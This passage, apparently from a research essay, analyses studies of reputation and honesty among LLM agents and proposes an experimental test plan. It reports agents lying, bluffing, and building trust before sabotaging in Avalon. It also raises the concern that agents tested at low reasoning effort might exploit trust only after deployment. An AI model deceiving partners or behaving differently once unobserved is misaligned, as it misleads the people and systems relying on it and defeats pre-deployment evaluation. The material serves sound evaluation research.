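| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

The chance of another round works like a discount factor, so raising it should make a bad record more harmful to a player. Defecting once gains the player 1. If later partners defect in return while the defection is visible, the player also loses at least 1 in each of those rounds. With three visible rounds, that loss is worth 1.5 at a chance of 0.7 and 2.4 at 0.9. At a chance of 0.8, it is worth 1.4 with two visible rounds and 2.4 with four (own calculation). The loss is larger than the gain in every setting, so cooperation is always possible. Theory does not strictly require more cooperation as the loss grows, but it gives no reason to expect less. Under the simple record, however, cooperation fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose.

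Part of this fall may come from the way the study weights rounds, because early rounds count for more when the chance of continuing is lower. If every run had 15 rounds, the first three would make up 66 per cent of the result at a chance of 0.7, but only 34 per cent at 0.9. If cooperation declines during a run, the measured level is lower at 0.9 even when the models behave identically in both settings. For the weighting to explain the whole difference, cooperation would have to drop from about 77 per cent in the first three rounds to 9 per cent afterwards (own calculation). Some decline is likely, because the models were more cooperative towards partners without a history, but one this steep would be surprising. Comparing the same round numbers across settings, without weights, would show how much of the fall comes from the models' behaviour.

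Weighting cannot explain the difference between two and three visible rounds, since the chance of continuing was the same in both cases. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models handle long histories badly. Another possible reason is that a longer record keeps each defection visible for longer, which gives later partners more chances to retaliate. GPT-4o sometimes randomised its choices to stay unpredictable, so partners could have defections to retaliate against even when no agent had started a conflict.

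Chance could plausibly explain both results. Under the richer record, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.89 points per round with two visible rounds, 1.09 with three and 1.80 with four, and it is hard to see how memory would make earnings fall and then recover.

These results don't show that fast decay works better, because the study has no condition that resembles slow decay. The agents saw lists of past actions, not scores, and a three-round window is about as noisy as a moving average with λ = 0.5.

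### Scores, gossip and the choice of partners

Cooperation collapse is a decline in cooperation, driven by self-interest, that leaves the whole group worse off. It can happen without a reputation collapse, for example when no one keeps reputation scores. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, which appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, tests whether RepuNet can prevent it.

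In RepuNet, an agent writes short assessments of its partner and itself after each encounter, each with a score from −1 to 1. It can pass gossip to a third agent, which judges how credible it is. The agent also decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future rounds.

The main experiments used 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. Their prompts described half of them as self-interested and half as altruistic. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which the recipient could break an agreed split. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, running it until cooperation stabilised. The table shows average cooperation rates over the last five rounds, with the reported variation in brackets.

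| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 (±0.04) | 0.85 (±0.03) | 0.98 (±0.02) |
| Without gossip | 0.90 (±0.04) | 0.81 (±0.04) | 0.96 (±0.01) |
| Without reputations | 0.46 (±0.21) | 0.29 (±0.07) | 0.26 (±0.34) |
| Without RepuNet | 0.09 (±0.07) | 0.19 (±0.06) | 0.17 (±0.08) |

Without RepuNet, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 9 per cent, although half the agents had altruistic prompts, so most of the altruists must have been defecting too. The full system prevented this collapse. In the same game, it raised cooperation to 95 per cent with Qwen3 plus and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without RepuNet.

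Removing gossip made little difference to cooperation. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, so it rarely warned agents about bad partners. Removing reputations reduced cooperation much more, though less than the paper's text suggests. The text puts cooperation without reputations below 20 per cent, but the paper's table gives 26 to 46 per cent.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from scores and how much from dropping contacts. Agents use reputations to decide which contacts to keep, so removing reputations also removes the basis for that decision. No condition keeps the scores but assigns partners at random.

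Partner choice can raise the cooperation rate even if no agent's conduct improves. Suppose the altruists always cooperate and the overall rate is 93 per cent. If all agents act equally often, the self-interested ones must cooperate in at least 86 per cent of their acts. But if others avoid the self-interested agents so much that they account for only 7 per cent of all acts, they could defect every time (own calculation). *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* reports that agents with good reputations formed clusters and isolated those with bad ones, so partner choice probably explains some of the increase. An operator can separate the effect of partner choice from that of better conduct by testing all four combinations of visible or hidden scores and chosen or assigned partners. The operator should also record how each agent behaves and how often it acts.

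### Reputations based on luck

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies reputation in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and one good player know who is evil. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on it. Evil team members can secretly sabotage the mission, and their side wins if three missions fail.

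All players ran GPT-5.1, and one group of five played 50 games in a row. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which they could read in later games. To measure reputation, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" in these notes. After 20 games, the player called Alice had 76 and Eve had 29. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on approved teams, 45.6 per cent more than the 103 for the two with the worst.

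This shows that the agents treated each other differently, but not that they had learned anything useful. Roles were assigned at random in each game and all players ran the same model, so a player's record was almost no help in predicting which side it would be on next. The notes partly recorded luck. In them, Alice was described as "straightforward" 28 times after games in which it had been good, and once after a game in which it had been evil. The players with good reputations may also have been good more often in the later games, or the model may have a bias toward names that come first in a list. Swapping the notes between players would have tested these possibilities. Some of the agents also questioned the use of past games, and in game 35 one warned that relying on them could be a trap.

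Ellawela also compared games with and without memory, running ten games at each of six group sizes. Evil players won 67 per cent of games with memory and 80 per cent of games without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten (own calculation).

Agents that reason more may exploit trust more. Evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 36 per cent of games at low reasoning effort, but in 9 of 12 games at medium or high effort. The sample is small, but it suggests that testing agents at a lower reasoning effort than they will use in deployment is risky, because they might start building trust and then exploiting it only after deployment.

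### Survival and honesty

Some tests measure whether a group survives rather than whether its members are honest. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) used a game in which agents build polluting industry, green industry and military units, and share a biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. An agent can attack a neighbour that has fewer military units. Both sides lose as many units as the defender had, and the attacker takes one block of industry for each unit it has left, up to the number the defender has. An attacker with five units against a defender's two would lose two units and take up to three blocks.

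The agents could declare their next attack in advance. In some conditions they had explicit permission to lie, and in some they could see how well their neighbours' earlier declarations had matched their actions. Agents lied even without permission. With permission they lied more, mainly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct backstabbing. Reputation memory and information about the state of the biosphere reduced depletion of the shared resource.

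Slower depletion does not show that reputation made the agents more honest. The record in this game measures whether agents did what they announced, so an agent that truthfully announces every attack has a perfect record. A lie can also do good, because an agent that announces an attack and never makes it leaves its neighbour unharmed. Bhandary and colleagues found more attacks when agents could observe their neighbours, but also more coexistence and a better-preserved biosphere.

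Honest agents can also do harm. The researchers told the agents that using green energy restores the biosphere, although it only slows the depletion. An agent that believed this could help destroy the resource while always telling the truth. A test of honesty therefore has to compare each declaration with the act that followed.

### A test plan

The plan below uses the running example with noisy ratings, which are good for 95 per cent of honest acts and 25 per cent of dishonest ones. The operator pays each agent w times its score in every round, which fixes the reputation weight exactly. The prompt should explain in numbers how a rating changes the score and how the score changes the payment. Otherwise, an agent may fail to react only because it wasn't told the rule.

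**Vary decay and weight together.** The table shows what the honesty condition predicts at β = 0.9 (own calculation).

| Decay rate λ | Smallest sufficient w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.7 | w = 1.5 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.81 | cheat | cheat | cheat | honest |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | cheat | cheat | honest | honest |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | cheat | honest | honest | honest |

An experimenter who varied only the decay rate would find no effect at w = 0.3 or w = 4, and might wrongly conclude that decay doesn't matter. Real models will not switch as sharply as the table suggests, but if they respond to the incentive at all, they should be more honest towards the lower right of the table.

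A test should run for several half-lives and give agents the same horizon in every condition. At λ = 0.02, the half-life is 34 rounds, so 100 rounds cover about three half-lives and leave 13 per cent of the starting score. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects only about ten rounds. To run the longer test without changing that horizon, the operator can give every agent a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each round, with a fresh copy taking over its name and score. The operator tells all agents about this chance in the same sentence, in every condition. Each agent then faces the same expected future in every round, and the operator doesn't need to weight early rounds more heavily, as CoopEval did.

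A hidden score and a random score can serve as controls. In the hidden condition, the register computes scores but shows them to nobody, and every agent gets the same fixed payment. In the random condition, agents get the same prompt as with real scores, but each one sees, and is paid according to, a score copied from an agent in another run. The copied score moves like a real one, but the agent's own conduct cannot affect it. If random scores produce more honesty than hidden ones, the models behave better just because they see a score. The difference in honesty between the real and random conditions measures the effect of the incentive.

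The test should include scripted agents whose conduct is known. Some should always be honest, some should always cheat, and some should cheat whenever their score is above the threshold for being hired. Scripts don't adapt, so the test also needs a few language models instructed to exploit the reputation rule. Varying the share of dishonest agents from none to half shows how many the system can tolerate. The first runs should assign partners at random, and later runs can let agents choose their own.

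A test should measure honesty, average reputation score and accuracy separately. Honesty is the share of acts by the ordinary language-model agents that are honest, counted from the test environment's own log rather than from ratings. The average score covers the same agents. Accuracy is measured on pairs of agents, including the scripted ones, in which one cheats more than the other over the next ten rounds. It is the share of those pairs in which the agent that cheats less had the higher score before those rounds. Chance alone would give 0.5.

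Agents in the same run influence each other, so the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents. If honesty rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between conditions requires about 17 runs per condition. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about six runs per condition are enough. With 20 agents and 100 rounds, six runs of each of the twelve combinations would require 144,000 decisions. A smaller version could test λ = 0.1 with w = 0.7 and w = 1.5, plus the hidden and random conditions, and would require 48,000 decisions (own calculation).

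Each kind of failure leaves a different pattern in the three measures:

| Failure | Honesty | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule lowers scores by itself | Steady | Falls | Mostly steady until scores reach the floor |
| The reputation weight is too small | Low, but rises with w | Low | High |
| Models ignore the score | The same at every w and in both controls | Follows conduct | High |
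| Models react to seeing a score, not to the incentive | The same with real and random scores, lower with hidden ones | Follows conduct | High with real scores |
| Raters become lenient | Steady or falling | Rises | Falls |
| Agents build a reputation and exploit it | Drops when an agent's score passes the hiring line | Stays near the line | Poor near the line |
| Conduct collapses | Falls to near zero and stays there | Falls afterwards | Still separates the scripted honest agents from the rest |
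| Ratings collapse | Steady at first | Falls to the floor | Close to 0.5 |

In the runs with partner choice, the share of honest interactions can rise even if individual agents don't become more honest. The score then helps clients avoid cheats but does not deter cheating. That may be enough for a marketplace with many honest agents, but not for one where most agents would cheat if they could.

The results also apply only to the models tested. If decay is slow, the score still mostly reflects the old model for the first ten rounds after a replacement, so an operator should repeat at least the smaller version of the test before replacing a model.
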